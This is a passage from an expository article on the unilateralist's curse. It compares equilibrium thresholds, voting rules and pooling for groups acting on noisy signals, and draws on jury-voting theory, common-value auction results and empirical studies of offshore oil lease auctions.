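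Machine learning researchers Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) later proved an even broader version of Armstrong's theorem in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. Their version covers any game in which all players receive the same payoff, even if only some of the players are interchangeable. They describe the result as apparently new, although Armstrong had proved the special case for unilateralist situations ten years earlier. They also showed that if the payoffs are slightly off, or the players have only nearly found the best rule, the rule is still close to an equilibrium. That is reassuring for actors who can only estimate the numbers in their own situation.

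An equilibrium, however, need not be a good rule. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, two self-driving taxis each choose between two groups of passengers, and each group is large enough to need both taxis. If each taxi tosses a coin, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. But tossing coins is the worst rule they could share, since they go to different groups half the time.

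### Changes that cost a single actor nothing

The equilibrium in the two-signal model is awkward because an actor that randomises must be indifferent between its options, so it loses nothing by always choosing either one. Armstrong proves more generally that when the best shared rule involves randomising, a single actor can change all of its randomised choices without affecting the expected payoff.

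In the example with five actors and 75% signals, the group makes the wrong decision 28.8% of the time if everyone acts on 43% of favourable signals. The error rate stays the same if one actor starts acting on all of its favourable signals, because the group misses fewer good initiatives but carries out more bad ones, and the two changes cancel out. It also stays the same if that actor never acts.

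If two actors go back to acting on every favourable signal, however, the error rate rises to 31.0%, and if all five do so, it reaches 38.2%. Each actor's change would have been harmless if the others had stuck to the rule. The equilibrium therefore gives an actor no reason either to abandon the rule or to follow it.

Randomising is also an odd thing to ask of a government or a team of scientists making an important decision. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, attribute both problems to the assumption of only two possible signals. In their model, signals vary continuously, and higher signals are stronger evidence of guilt. They proved that, for any voting rule, such a jury has exactly one symmetric equilibrium in which jurors' votes depend on their signals. In that equilibrium, each juror votes to convict if her signal is above a cutoff. Only a juror whose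 signal falls exactly on the cutoff is indifferent, which has probability zero, and every other juror would do worse by changing her vote.

The threshold of 0.54 in the noisy-estimate model works the same way. An actor that goes back to acting on any estimate above zero does damage by itself, because initiatives it estimates at between 0 and 0.54 are harmful on average when the other actor holds back. But the loss is small for estimates just below the threshold, so an actor has only a weak incentive to apply it precisely.

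Duggan and Martinelli also show how to remove the randomisation from the two-signal model. Suppose that each signal comes with a number between 0 and 2, and that all numbers above 1 are equally strong evidence in favour of the initiative. Five actors with 75% signals could agree to act only on numbers above 1.57, and they would then act on 43% of their favourable signals. In practice, the actors could use some irrelevant detail of the evidence in place of the number, as long as it varied independently from one actor to the next.

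### Other equilibria

The symmetric equilibrium isn't the only one. The simplest alternative is that everyone carries out the initiative whatever their signals. An actor gains nothing by holding back if at least one other is certain to go ahead, because the initiative happens anyway. Duggan and Martinelli note that juries have similar equilibria, in which jurors ignore their evidence. This equilibrium is hard to take seriously as advice, because it gives the same result as having no evidence. It is also fragile, because if each of the others might hold back by accident, an actor with an unfavourable signal should hold back too.

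Armstrong remarks that the group could plausibly do better by giving the actors different roles. In the two-signal model, suppose that one actor acts on every favourable signal and the other four never act. The first actor is then in the position of someone deciding alone, so it is right to follow its signal. If another actor has a favourable signal and supposes that the first has held back, the two signals cancel out, and it has no reason to step in. This arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, and its error rate is 25%, compared with 28.8% for the symmetric equilibrium.

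Even a partial move in this direction helps. Suppose that, starting from the symmetric equilibrium, one actor begins to act on all its favourable signals while another stops acting. Either change alone would have no effect, but together they reduce the error rate to 27.2%. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games with a common payoff, giving players slightly different strategies can improve on the best shared rule if, and only if, that rule involves randomising.

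The result depends on every signal being equally strong. In the noisy-estimate model, having one actor decide while the rest never act is not an equilibrium. Suppose two actors agree that the first will act on any estimate above zero and the second will never act. The second should break the agreement whenever its estimate is above 0.84, because it should then expect the initiative to be good even if the first has held back. Once the first actor expects this, it should raise its own threshold to 0.41, and further adjustments move both thresholds toward 0.54. Each adjustment makes both actors better off, so the shared threshold is better than letting one of them decide.

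The threshold may not have a large advantage over a simpler rule. Bostrom and colleagues find that with five actors, letting the tallest one decide gives nearly the same payoff. If the actors are willing to follow a norm without recalculating what would be best in each case, it hardly matters that the norm isn't an equilibrium.

Choosing among the equilibria is harder than finding them. In the two-signal model with five actors, any one or more of them can follow the rule for a group of that size while the others never act. If three actors each act on 70% of their favourable signals, for example, a fourth with a favourable signal should still hold back, because the restraint of the three outweighs its own signal. This gives 31 equilibria, one for each such subset. An actor that knows all the mathematics still can't tell whether it is supposed to be one of those who sometimes act.

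The group can do badly if its members are wrong about who decides. If each actor believes that it decides, they all act naively and the error rate is 38.2%. If each believes that someone else decides, nobody ever acts and the group misses every good initiative. If each actor instead appoints itself the decider at random, with probability one in five, it acts on 20% of favourable signals. The error rate is then 33.5%, which is worse than in the symmetric equilibrium.

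Emmons and colleagues illustrate the same point with ten robots that must each choose one of three actions, a, b or c. They earn 1 if they all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. Any other combination earns nothing. The second arrangement is better, but robots that must all follow the same strategy can reach it only by luck, so they should all choose a.

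To take different roles, actors need a way to settle who does what, such as a law, a conversation, or a publicly known fact like height. Actors who can't communicate may have none of these. The symmetric equilibrium is the natural choice for them because it doesn't require singling anyone out. But they still have to expect one another to follow it. An actor who expects the others to be naive, or never to act, should use a different threshold.

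## How the threshold performs with few and with many actors

How well the correction works depends mainly on how strong a single actor's evidence can be. If there is a limit to how strongly one actor's evidence can favour the initiative, even a huge group that reasons correctly keeps making mistakes, and it can do worse than one actor deciding alone. Without such a limit, the group's mistakes disappear as it grows, though often slowly.

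### When every favourable signal is equally strong

In the two-signal model with 75% accuracy, no signal can favour the initiative by more than 3 to 1. The table compares naive actors, "corrected" actors who follow the symmetric equilibrium, and actors who accept a majority vote. The error rate is the average of the chance of missing a good initiative and the chance of carrying out a bad one.

| Number of actors | Naive | Corrected | Majority vote |
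|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 29.7% | 27.3% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 38.2% | 28.8% | 10.4% |
| 15 | 49.3% | 30.2% | 1.7% |
| Very many | 50% | 30.8% | 0% |

The correction keeps action from becoming almost certain as the group grows, but three or more corrected actors still do worse than one actor deciding alone. Fifteen actors together have far more evidence than one, but they waste most of it, because each does not act on 85% of its favourable signals and the others never learn of them. A majority vote uses every signal. With an odd number of actors, no rule could use the evidence better, because all the signals are equally strong and pooling them would lead to the same decision.

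One actor alone misses 25% of good initiatives and carries out 25% of bad ones. Corrected groups miss fewer good initiatives but carry out many more bad ones. Three corrected actors miss 10.8% of good initiatives and carry out 43.7% of bad ones, while fifteen miss 17.7% and carry out 42.6%. Performance declines further from three actors to fifteen because the group misses more good initiatives.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out in their 1998 paper where the two error rates end up as the group grows. Their formulas follow from the probability q of acting on a favourable signal, which the previous section derived:

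1. Write L for the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). When N is large, q is close to L / ((2p − 1)N). With 75% signals this is 2.2/N.
2. If the initiative is good, each actor goes ahead with probability pq, so the expected number who do approaches pL/(2p − 1). If it is bad, the expected number approaches (1 − p)L/(2p − 1). With 75% signals, these numbers are 1.65 and 0.55.
3. Many actors, each with a small and independent chance of going ahead, produce a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of a zero is e raised to minus the expected number.
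4. The chance of missing a good initiative therefore approaches ((1 − p)/p)^(p/(2p−1)), and the chance of carrying out a bad one approaches 1 − ((1 − p)/p)^((1−p)/(2p−1)).

With p = 0.75, the limits are 19.2% and 42.3%, which average 30.8%. Adding actors stops mattering because each becomes proportionally more cautious, so the expected number who go ahead stays at about 1.65 for a good initiative and 0.55 for a bad one. Those numbers are too close for the group to tell good initiatives from bad ones reliably.

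More accurate signals reduce the errors, but one actor alone benefits more:

| Accuracy of signals | Error rate of one actor alone | Large group: misses a good initiative | Large group: carries out a bad one | Large group: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 29.6% | 55.6% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 25% | 19.2% | 42.3% | 30.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.4% | 24.0% | 16.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 2.8% |

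At 99% accuracy, a large corrected group makes mistakes nearly three times as often as a single actor. The balance between the two errors also depends on how harmful each one is. If carrying out a bad initiative is twice as harmful as missing a good one, a large group with signals that are 75% accurate carries out only 18.4% of bad initiatives but misses 54.4% of good ones.

### When some signals are much stronger than others

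The results change if evidence varies in strength. Suppose the initiative is worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and each actor sees its value plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. An estimate of x is e^(2x) times as likely if the initiative is good as if it is bad. That ratio is 7 for an estimate of 1, 55 for 2 and 403 for 3, and it grows without limit as the estimate rises.

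The indifference condition for the shared threshold t is now 2t = (N − 1) × ln[Φ(t + 1)/Φ(t − 1)], where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The left side measures the borderline actor's own evidence and the right side the restraint of the others. Solving it gives these average error rates:

| Number of actors | Threshold | Corrected | Naive | All estimates pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
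| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 11.2% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 1.14 | 6.6% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| 15 | 1.76 | 3.2% | 46.3% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 1.0% | 50% | practically 0 |

In this model, extra actors help as long as they all correct for the curse. In the group of a hundred, if the initiative is good, an actor's error has to exceed 1.63 for its estimate to pass the threshold. This happens 5.2% of the time, so about five of the hundred go ahead. If the initiative is bad, the error has to exceed 3.63. Each actor has a 0.014% chance of that, and the chance that anyone in the group goes ahead is 1.4%. Each actor is therefore about 360 times as likely to go ahead when the initiative is good as when it is bad. In the two-signal model that ratio is always 3, however rarely the actors go ahead.

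Adding actors improves results more slowly when they only correct their thresholds than when they pool their estimates. A hundred corrected actors do about as well as five or six who pool, and a thousand do about as well as eight who pool.

### Bounded and unbounded evidence

The difference between the two models is an instance of a general theorem. In the published version of their jury paper (2001), Duggan and Martinelli proved that the probability of a mistaken verdict goes to zero as the jury grows, unless the verdict requires unanimity and the likelihood ratio is bounded. The abstract of their 1998 draft leaves out the condition on the likelihood ratio, which gives the impression that the probability never goes to zero under unanimity, but the theorem in the draft includes a condition of this kind.

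A limit on how strongly a signal can favour the initiative matters because a borderline signal exactly offsets the restraint of all the others. In a large group, one more actor's restraint adds almost nothing, so the whole group's inaction is about as strong evidence against the initiative as a borderline signal is for it. If no signal can favour the initiative by more than 3 to 1, inaction by the whole group can be at most three times as likely for a bad initiative as for a good one. A large group that left every bad initiative alone would therefore miss at least a third of the good ones. With normally distributed errors there is no such limit, so the group can raise its threshold until a borderline estimate favours the initiative by 100 to 1 or 1,000 to 1, and the whole group's inaction is then equally strong evidence against it.

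Only the limit on how strongly a signal can favour the initiative matters, as Duggan and Martinelli show with an example in which signals follow an exponential distribution. For instance, each actor might measure a warning sign that averages 1 if the initiative is good and 3 if it is bad. A very high reading can be overwhelming evidence against the initiative, but a reading of zero, the most reassuring result possible, favours it by only 3 to 1. Under the equilibrium threshold, the group misses 19.2% of good initiatives and carries out 42.3% of bad ones. The two-signal model with 75% accuracy approaches these same rates as the number of actors grows, while in the exponential example they hold exactly for any number of actors, including one.

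In a large group, even very strong evidence against the initiative doesn't help, because an actor can express it only by holding back, which nearly everyone does anyway. The group can't tell an actor with a devastating objection from one with a mildly encouraging result.

The same theorem implies that the trouble comes from letting a single actor decide. If the initiative needed support from any fixed share of the group, even a tenth, the error rate would approach zero as the group grew. Requiring a small fixed number of supporters reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In the two-signal model with 75% accuracy, requiring at least two supporters lowers a large group's error rate from 30.8% to 23.0%, slightly better than one actor alone, and requiring five lowers it to 11.5%. These figures assume that actors adjust to the new rule by becoming less cautious, since none of them can launch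 the initiative alone.

### When winning bids reveal the true value

Auction theorists reached the same condition by asking whether competition reveals what an object is worth, a question Robert Wilson studied in 1977. Milgrom (1979), in *A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information*, found the necessary and sufficient condition on bidders' information for the winning bid in a sealed-bid auction to converge to the object's value as the number of bidders grows. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2022), in *A common-value auction with state-dependent participation*, restate this condition for an object whose value is either high or low. The winning bid approaches the true value exactly when there is no limit to how strongly a signal can favour the high value.

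Martinelli (2002), in *Convergence results for unanimous voting*, made the connection explicit by deriving a necessary condition for unanimous votes to converge on the decision that fully informed voters would make, and showing that it is equivalent to Milgrom's. Under some continuity assumptions, the condition is also sufficient for some sequence of equilibria to converge. So in the limit of many actors, a group of potential unilateralists that corrects properly will almost always decide correctly under the same conditions in which a large auction would reveal the value of a diamond or an oil tract.

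The same condition applies to both problems because both outcomes depend on the highest signal. The outcome reveals the value if the highest of many signals is almost certain to be strong when the value is high and almost certain to be weaker when it is low. With bounded signals, the winning bid gives only partial information about the value. In an ordinary large auction of the kind that Lauermann and Wolinsky describe, the winning bid is higher on average for a valuable object than for a poor one, but it doesn't show for certain which one is on sale.

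Selling more objects helps for the same reason that requiring more backers does. Pesendorfer and Swinkels's *The Loser's Curse and Information Aggregation in Common Value Auctions* (1997) analyses auctions of k identical objects in which every winner pays the highest losing bid. It proves that the price converges to the true value if and only if both the number of objects and the number of losing bidders grow without limit. The price then depends on a bidder in the middle of a large field rather than on one extreme signal.

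How fast the price converges to the true value also depends on the bidders' information. In *Rates of information aggregation in common value auctions*, Hong and Shum found that with n bidders and k objects, the rate is proportional to n/√k under Wilson's assumptions and to √k under those of Pesendorfer and Swinkels. Doubling the number of bidders for the same objects would then halve the typical error in the first setting and leave it unchanged in the second.

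### The highest of many estimates

Whether the highest estimate is informative depends on how common very large errors are. If errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation is 0.67 for the largest of five errors and 0.43 for the largest of a hundred. The largest error thus becomes more predictable as the group grows, and the actors can allow for it. The largest of a hundred errors averages 2.51, so the highest estimate is typically around 3.5 if the initiative is worth +1 and around 1.5 if it is worth −1. The threshold of 2.63 lies between the two, so the highest estimate rarely falls on the wrong side of it.

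The spread shrinks very slowly, however. With a thousand actors the standard deviation is still 0.35, which is why a thousand actors who don't communicate do only as well as eight who do.

Other kinds of error give very different results. The next table shows the average error rate when all actors use the best shared threshold and the initiative's value is still +1 or −1. Uniform errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.73 and 1.73. Laplace errors have a sharper peak and fatter tails than normal ones, so very large errors are more common. The uniform, normal and Laplace errors all have a standard deviation of 1. Cauchy errors have such fat tails that their standard deviation is infinite, and half of them are larger than 1 in size.

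| Distribution of errors | 1 actor | 5 actors | 15 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 21.1% | 0.7% | below 0.001% | practically 0 |
| Normal | 15.9% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Laplace | 12.2% | 8.5% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| Cauchy | 25.0% | 28.7% | 39.7% | 48.3% |

Uniform errors are the easiest to deal with because they have a maximum size. No actor can have an estimate above 0.73 if the initiative is bad, so an estimate above that level proves it is good. If the actors set their threshold there, they never carry out a bad initiative, and the more actors there are, the more likely at least one is to carry out a good one. Martinelli's abstract mentions an example in which convergence "may be reasonably fast", and the uniform row shows how fast it can be when a single estimate can prove that an initiative is good.

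With Laplace errors, no estimate favours the initiative by more than about 17 to 1. The spread of the highest estimate stops shrinking once the group reaches a modest size, so adding actors lowers the error rate at first and then raises it towards 10.6%, slightly below the rate for one actor alone.

With Cauchy errors, the highest of a hundred errors exceeds 46 half the time, so changing the initiative's value by 2 has almost no effect on the highest estimate. Very high estimates mostly reflect large errors, so they are weak evidence. An estimate of 10 favours the initiative by only 1.5 to 1, while an estimate of 1.4 favours it by 5.8 to 1. Duggan and Martinelli, like most other theorists, assume that a higher signal is never weaker evidence, which is false here. Actors who knew that their errors were like this should act on moderately high estimates and ignore very high ones. A large group's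 error rate would then tend to 21%, instead of 50% with a simple threshold.

The strength of real evidence is probably bounded more often than the normal model suggests, because analysts sometimes make blunders unrelated to the initiative. Suppose an actor's errors are normal 99% of the time, but in the remaining 1% its estimate is meaningless, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 3. An estimate of about 2.6 is then the strongest evidence for the initiative, favouring it by 73 to 1, and higher estimates are less convincing. Even if the actors know this and use the best shared rule, the group's error rate approaches 3.5%, rather than zero, as the group grows.

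### Six strategies compared

Bostrom and colleagues compared the threshold with other strategies for five actors in the noisy-estimate model. They plotted the expected payoff at each true value of the initiative for naive actors, actors who use the best threshold, actors who know the true value, and groups that vote by majority, pool all their estimates, or let their tallest member decide. They concluded that majority voting comes close to the best possible payoff, and that the threshold and the tallest-decides rule do nearly as well without communication.

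Averaging the payoffs over all the values the initiative might have, weighted by the prior in their model, makes the comparison easier to read. An initiative that goes ahead contributes its true value, and one that doesn't contributes nothing. The table gives each strategy's average payoff as a share of what omniscient actors would achieve, with a column for a much larger group:

| Strategy | 5 actors | 100 actors |
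|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | 100% | 100% |
| Pool all estimates | 91% | over 99% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 99% |
| Best shared threshold | 83% | 92% |
| Tallest decides | 71% | 71% |
| Naive | 53% | 6% |

These averages support the paper's conclusion about the threshold more than its claim that letting the tallest actor decide comes close to the same payoff. With five actors, the threshold recovers 30 of the 47 percentage points that naive actors lose, and letting the tallest decide recovers 18. The threshold does better because it uses everyone's evidence, if only crudely. For an initiative of value −1, the chance that someone goes ahead is 57.8% with five naive actors, 15.9% if the tallest decides, and 8.0% with the threshold. For one of value +1, the chance that nobody goes ahead is 15.9% if the tallest decides and 5.1% with the threshold.

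This advantage grows with the size of the group, because a single decider gains nothing from the presence of others. But the ranking depends on the model's normally distributed errors, and it reverses in the two-signal model. The tallest-decides rule also requires the actors to know much less, since they don't need to know how many others there are or how large the errors tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues object that the rule offers no protection if the tallest actor is biased, and that few groups would accept it.

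In this model, the average payoff from any shared threshold equals the height, at that threshold, of the probability curve for the group's highest estimate. The best threshold is therefore the most likely value of the highest estimate, which is 1.13 for five actors. An actor should act only if its own estimate is higher than the highest estimate usually is in a group like its own.

Bostrom and colleagues also propose a norm that actors who can't hold a vote should go ahead only if a majority of those able to act would probably be in favour. In the noisy-estimate model, this norm changes nothing unless the actor has independent knowledge of the others' views. An actor with an estimate of 1 expects the others' estimates to average 0.5, so it predicts a majority in favour, as does any actor with an estimate above zero. All five actors would then behave naively while believing they had deferred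 to the group. Bostrom and colleagues note that the norm helps only if the optimistic actors realise they are optimistic.

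## When some actors know more than others

The models so far give every actor equally good evidence. In practice, one state may have studied aerosols for a decade while the rest have read a summary. Restraint from a well-informed actor is stronger evidence than restraint from a poorly informed one, so an actor also has to consider who would be holding back.

Take an expert whose signal is right 90% of the time and six novices whose signals are right 60% of the time. The two-signal model otherwise stays the same, and everyone knows who the expert is. Suppose the expert follows its own signal. A novice with a favourable signal can then reason as follows:

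1. Its own signal gives odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, that the initiative is good.
2. The expert holds back from 90% of bad initiatives and only 10% of good ones, so its restraint multiplies those odds by 1/9.
3. If the expert holds back, the odds are therefore 1 to 6, and the chance that the initiative is good is 14%.

The novice should hold back, and restraint by the other novices could only lower the figure. The same goes for every novice, so none ever acts. The expert is then effectively deciding alone and is right to follow its signal. The error rate is 10%. If the novices all use the same rule and nobody acts on an unfavourable signal, this is the only equilibrium.

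Equally informed actors could also do better by letting one of them decide, but they have no way to choose which one. A difference in knowledge settles that choice, although a very small difference may not. If the expert is right 61% of the time, a novice that supposes the expert holds back puts the chance that the initiative is good at 49%, so it should leave the decision to the expert. But with six novices, there is also a second equilibrium at this accuracy, in which the novices follow the rule for a group of six and the expert never acts. The expert has to be right about 62% of the time to rule this out.

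### The evidence that novices keep to themselves

The arrangement wastes whatever the novices know. Suppose the expert has a favourable signal and all six novices have unfavourable ones. The expert's signal gives odds of 9 to 1 that the initiative is good, and each novice's signal multiplies those odds by 2/3. Someone who saw all seven signals would put the chance at 44% and would stop the initiative. But the novices hold back whatever their signals are, so the expert learns nothing from their restraint. It remains 90% confident and goes ahead.

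With six novices this hardly matters, because they could overrule the expert only by all disagreeing with it, which happens in fewer than 1% of cases. The loss grows with the number of novices:

| Number of novices | Error rate if the expert decides | Error rate if everyone pools their signals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 10% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 1.2% |

A hundred poorly informed actors know much more between them than one expert does, but they can't use that knowledge without communicating.

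Novices should sometimes act if their evidence varies in strength. Suppose the initiative is worth +1 or −1, and one expert and one novice each see its value plus a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the expert and 1 for the novice. In equilibrium, the expert acts on any estimate above 0.03, while the novice needs an estimate of 1.8, which would make it 97% sure that the initiative is good if it were deciding alone. Together they make mistakes 2.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the expert alone and 1.3% if they pooled their estimates. So a novice with very strong evidence shouldn't defer, but such evidence is too rare to help the group much.

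### The swing voter's curse

In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment, even though such proposals come first on the ballot. The trouble of voting can't explain the gap, because the people who abstained on the amendment were already in the voting booth. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) proposes that people who know little about a question abstain because they do better to leave it to those who know more.

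In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that may be cheap or expensive. Everyone wants the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it isn't. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do, and the uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that the alternative is expensive.

If the uninformed all vote for the status quo, an uninformed vote can matter only when somebody else has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters do that, and only if the alternative is cheap. An uninformed voter should therefore vote for the alternative, even though she thinks it is 90% likely to be the wrong choice. But if all the uninformed voters do this, each of them should switch back to the status quo.

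Uninformed voters can escape this circle by abstaining. If the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed vote matters only when there is exactly one informed voter and the vote goes against that voter, creating a tie. Abstaining is therefore strictly better, even though voting takes no effort and the uninformed voter has a strong opinion about which side is probably right.

In a unilateralist situation, a novice can abstain by holding back, which leaves the decision to the expert. A novice who acts overrules an expert who held back. In the blocking version, where any member can veto the action, a veto overrules an expert who wanted to go ahead, so a poorly informed member should normally not use it.

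Elections also have partisans, who vote the same way whatever the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that enough uninformed independents should vote to offset any advantage that partisans give one side, and the rest should abstain. In one example, 36% of the electorate are partisans of one candidate, 28% are partisans of the other, and 36% are independents, a tenth of whom are informed. About two-thirds of the independents abstain. As the electorate grows, the candidate that fully informed voters would have chosen becomes almost certain to win. In a unilateralist situation, however, nobody can offset an actor that goes ahead regardless of the evidence.

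This also works when knowledge comes in more than two levels. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, expertise varies continuously, so every citizen at least slightly favours one side. Many still ignore their own signals and abstain.

### Auctions with one better-informed bidder

The same reasoning gives a different result when the better-informed party is a rival. *Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) analyses auctions in which one bidder has private information about a common value and the others have only public information. In equilibrium, the less informed bidders make no profit on average.

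For example, suppose everyone knows that an oil tract is equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $10 million, but only one firm knows the exact value. That firm should bid half the value. The others should bid unpredictably, so that the highest of their bids is equally likely to be anything up to $5 million. An uninformed firm that bids $3 million wins only if the tract is worth less than $6 million. In those cases the tract is worth $3 million on average, so the firm breaks even.

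Unlike the novices, uninformed firms have to bid some of the time. If they always stayed out, the informed firm would offer only the minimum price, and an uninformed firm could profit by bidding slightly more. Novices can stay out permanently because the expert wants the same outcome as they do and so has no reason to exploit their absence.

Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, tested the theory on offshore oil and gas leases. When a company struck oil, the US government often auctioned the neighboring tracts, known as drainage tracts. Firms with leases next to such a tract had drilling results from their own wells, while other firms had to rely on seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe.

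The study covers 114 drainage tracts off Louisiana and Texas that the government sold between 1959 and 1969. At least one neighbouring firm bid on 83% of them, and at least one outside firm bid on 68%. The neighbours won 62% of the tracts they bid on and earned large profits, while the outsiders roughly broke even. Average profits, in 1972 dollars, were $4.6 million on drainage tracts and $1.2 million on "wildcat" tracts in unexplored areas. Yet drainage tracts attracted fewer bidders, 2.7 on average compared with 3.5. According to the theory, this is because outsiders are cautious when they know that a neighbour is better informed.

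The outsiders' results also show how much an expert's restraint can reveal. Hendricks and Porter (1993), in *Bidding behaviour in OCS drainage auctions*, extended the data to 1979 and separated the tracts that outsiders won according to whether a neighbour had also bid:

| Tracts won by outsiders, 1959–79 | Number | Share that proved productive | Average profit before subtracting the winning bid |
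|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbour bid | 29 | 34% | −$0.5 million |
| A neighbour bid and lost | 70 | 59% | $8.5 million |

Net of their winning bids, outsiders lost an average of $1.85 million on tracts that no neighbour bid on and made an average of $1.91 million on the others. These net figures cover only sales up to 1973, and the first is an average over 12 tracts, so the gross figures in the table are better evidence. An outsider that won a tract no neighbour had bid on was in the same position as a novice that acts when the expert holds back. Neighbours' profits didn't depend on whether any outsider had bid, as one would expect if the outsiders knew nothing that the neighbours didn't.

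Hendricks, Porter and Spady (1989), in *Random Reservation Prices and Bidding Behavior in OCS Drainage Auctions*, found that the pattern lasted. Neighbours and outsiders each took part and won at almost the same rates after 1969 as before, despite the price increases of the 1970s and an influx of bidders for wildcat tracts.

However, Hernando-Veciana's *Successful Uninformed Bidding* shows that when an auction sells several identical objects, worse-informed bidders can win more often than better-informed ones and sometimes do better overall. Their chances improve with the number of objects, so the expert's advantage is most secure when there is only one, the case that resembles the unilateralist's curse.

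### When actors share their evidence

Of the 114 drainage tracts, 74 had more than one neighbouring leaseholder, but fewer than a quarter of those 74 drew bids from more than one of the neighbours. Hendricks and Porter conclude that the neighbours probably coordinated. If so, an outsider that sees three neighbours decline to bid should count their restraint as one judgement rather than three.

Actors can make the same mistakes without coordinating. Suppose five naive actors each have a signal that is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the restraint of the other four lowers the confidence of an actor with a favourable signal from 75% to 3.6%, as before. At the other extreme, all five read the same report and draw the same conclusion, so they all act or all hold back. An actor with a favourable signal is then never decisive. If the others held back anyway, their reason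 would have to be unrelated to the report, so the chance that the initiative is good would still be 75%.

If the actors all rely on the same report, there is no curse, but pooling their views doesn't help them either, because they would only be comparing copies of that report.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. In the noisy-estimate model with two actors, the equilibrium threshold is 0.54 if their errors are independent, 0.39 if half the variance of their errors comes from a common source, and 0.18 if nine-tenths does. If their errors are identical, the threshold is zero, the same as for a single actor. An actor that treats its colleagues' opinions as independent when they all come from one climate model will therefore be too cautious.

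Overlap between what novices and experts know has the opposite effect, lowering the chance that the initiative is good. The 14% figure assumes that the novice's signal is independent of the expert's. If the novice only has a garbled version of what the expert already knows, its favourable signal adds nothing once the expert has held back, and the chance is 10%. Hendricks and Porter make a similar assumption about the oil firms, that the neighbours' drilling results make the outsiders' surveys redundant.

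### Extra evidence and different judgement

An actor that is more optimistic than the others may have evidence they lack, or may weigh the same evidence differently. The two cases call for different responses.

Suppose five actors read the same report, which is right 75% of the time, but each has a 10% chance of misunderstanding it. One of them thinks the report is favourable and the other four, who are naive, hold back. The odds are 729 to 1 that the optimist misread the report rather than that the other four did. The optimist should therefore conclude that the report is unfavourable and that the initiative has only a 25% chance of being good. Further dissenters would make almost no difference, because they can only confirm that the report is unfavourable, and the report may be wrong.

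Now suppose the optimist agrees with the others that the report is unfavourable, but has also run its own test, which is right 95% of the time and came out favourable. The test gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour and the report gives 3 to 1 against, so the initiative has an 86% chance of being good. The others' restraint is no reason to doubt the test, since they haven't seen it. The optimist should go ahead, or show the others the result if it can do so safely.

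When one actor favours acting and four hold back, an outsider can't tell whether the one knows more than the others. The actor can check by trying to name something it knows that they don't. General confidence in its own judgement isn't enough, because the others may be equally confident in theirs. If the actor can name something, it should still ask whether others could have had the same evidence and decided against acting.

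When the disagreement is about values, an actor that cares less about the possible harm than the others may reasonably set a lower threshold for acting. The others' restraint is still evidence about the facts, but the actor doesn't have to adopt their view of how bad the harm would be.

### When nobody knows who the expert is

The first example depends on the actors knowing who the expert is. If none of the seven knows, including the expert, their best shared rule is to act on 29% of their favourable signals. This gives an error rate of 39%, compared with 10% when they know.

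Actors may have a fair idea of how good their own evidence is without knowing about the others'. Suppose each actor's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, and each knows only its own. In the symmetric equilibrium, an actor acts if its signal is favourable and its accuracy is above a cutoff c. Each of the others then holds back from a good initiative with probability c² and from a bad one with probability c(2 − c). An actor exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so

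c/(1 − c) = ((2 − c)/c)^(N−1).

The cutoff is 67% for two actors, 82% for five and 93% for twenty. With five actors, the error rate is 14.5%. The average accuracy is 75%, as in the earlier example, but the error rate is 28.8% when all five actors have that accuracy. The group does better here because the poorly informed actors recognise that they are and don't act. If the actors could also compare their accuracies and let the best informed decide, the error rate would fall to 8.3%.

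This relies on the actors judging their own expertise correctly. Suppose there are two actors, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and neither is sure which one it is. If an actor gets a favourable signal and expects the other to follow whatever signal it gets, the first should act only if it thinks it is probably the expert. If both judge correctly, the error rate is 10%. If both think they are the expert, both follow their signals and the error rate is 25%. If each thinks the other is the expert, neither acts and the group misses every good initiative.

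The expert can't make up for an overconfident novice. If the expert has a favourable signal and the novice holds back, the initiative is still 86% likely to be good, so the expert should go ahead as before. If the expert has an unfavourable signal and the novice goes ahead, the expert can't undo it. The expert can only help beforehand, by making sure the others know it is the expert.

### Signals of unknown accuracy

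Not knowing how accurate everyone's signals are does much less damage than not knowing whose are more accurate. As noted earlier, accuracy has little effect on how often equally informed actors should act on a favourable signal. If five such actors have signals that are right 75% of the time, but all believe the figure is 60% or all believe it is 90%, the error rate stays between 28.8% and 29.1%, almost exactly what it would be if they knew the true figure.

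Research on juries points the same way. *Unanimity under Ambiguity* (Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two kinds of uncertainty under the unanimity rule. In an earlier paper, jurors knew only a range for the accuracy of their signals, and each chose the vote with the best worst-case result over that range (maxmin expected utility). This barely changed the form of the equilibria and generally made the more serious error less common.

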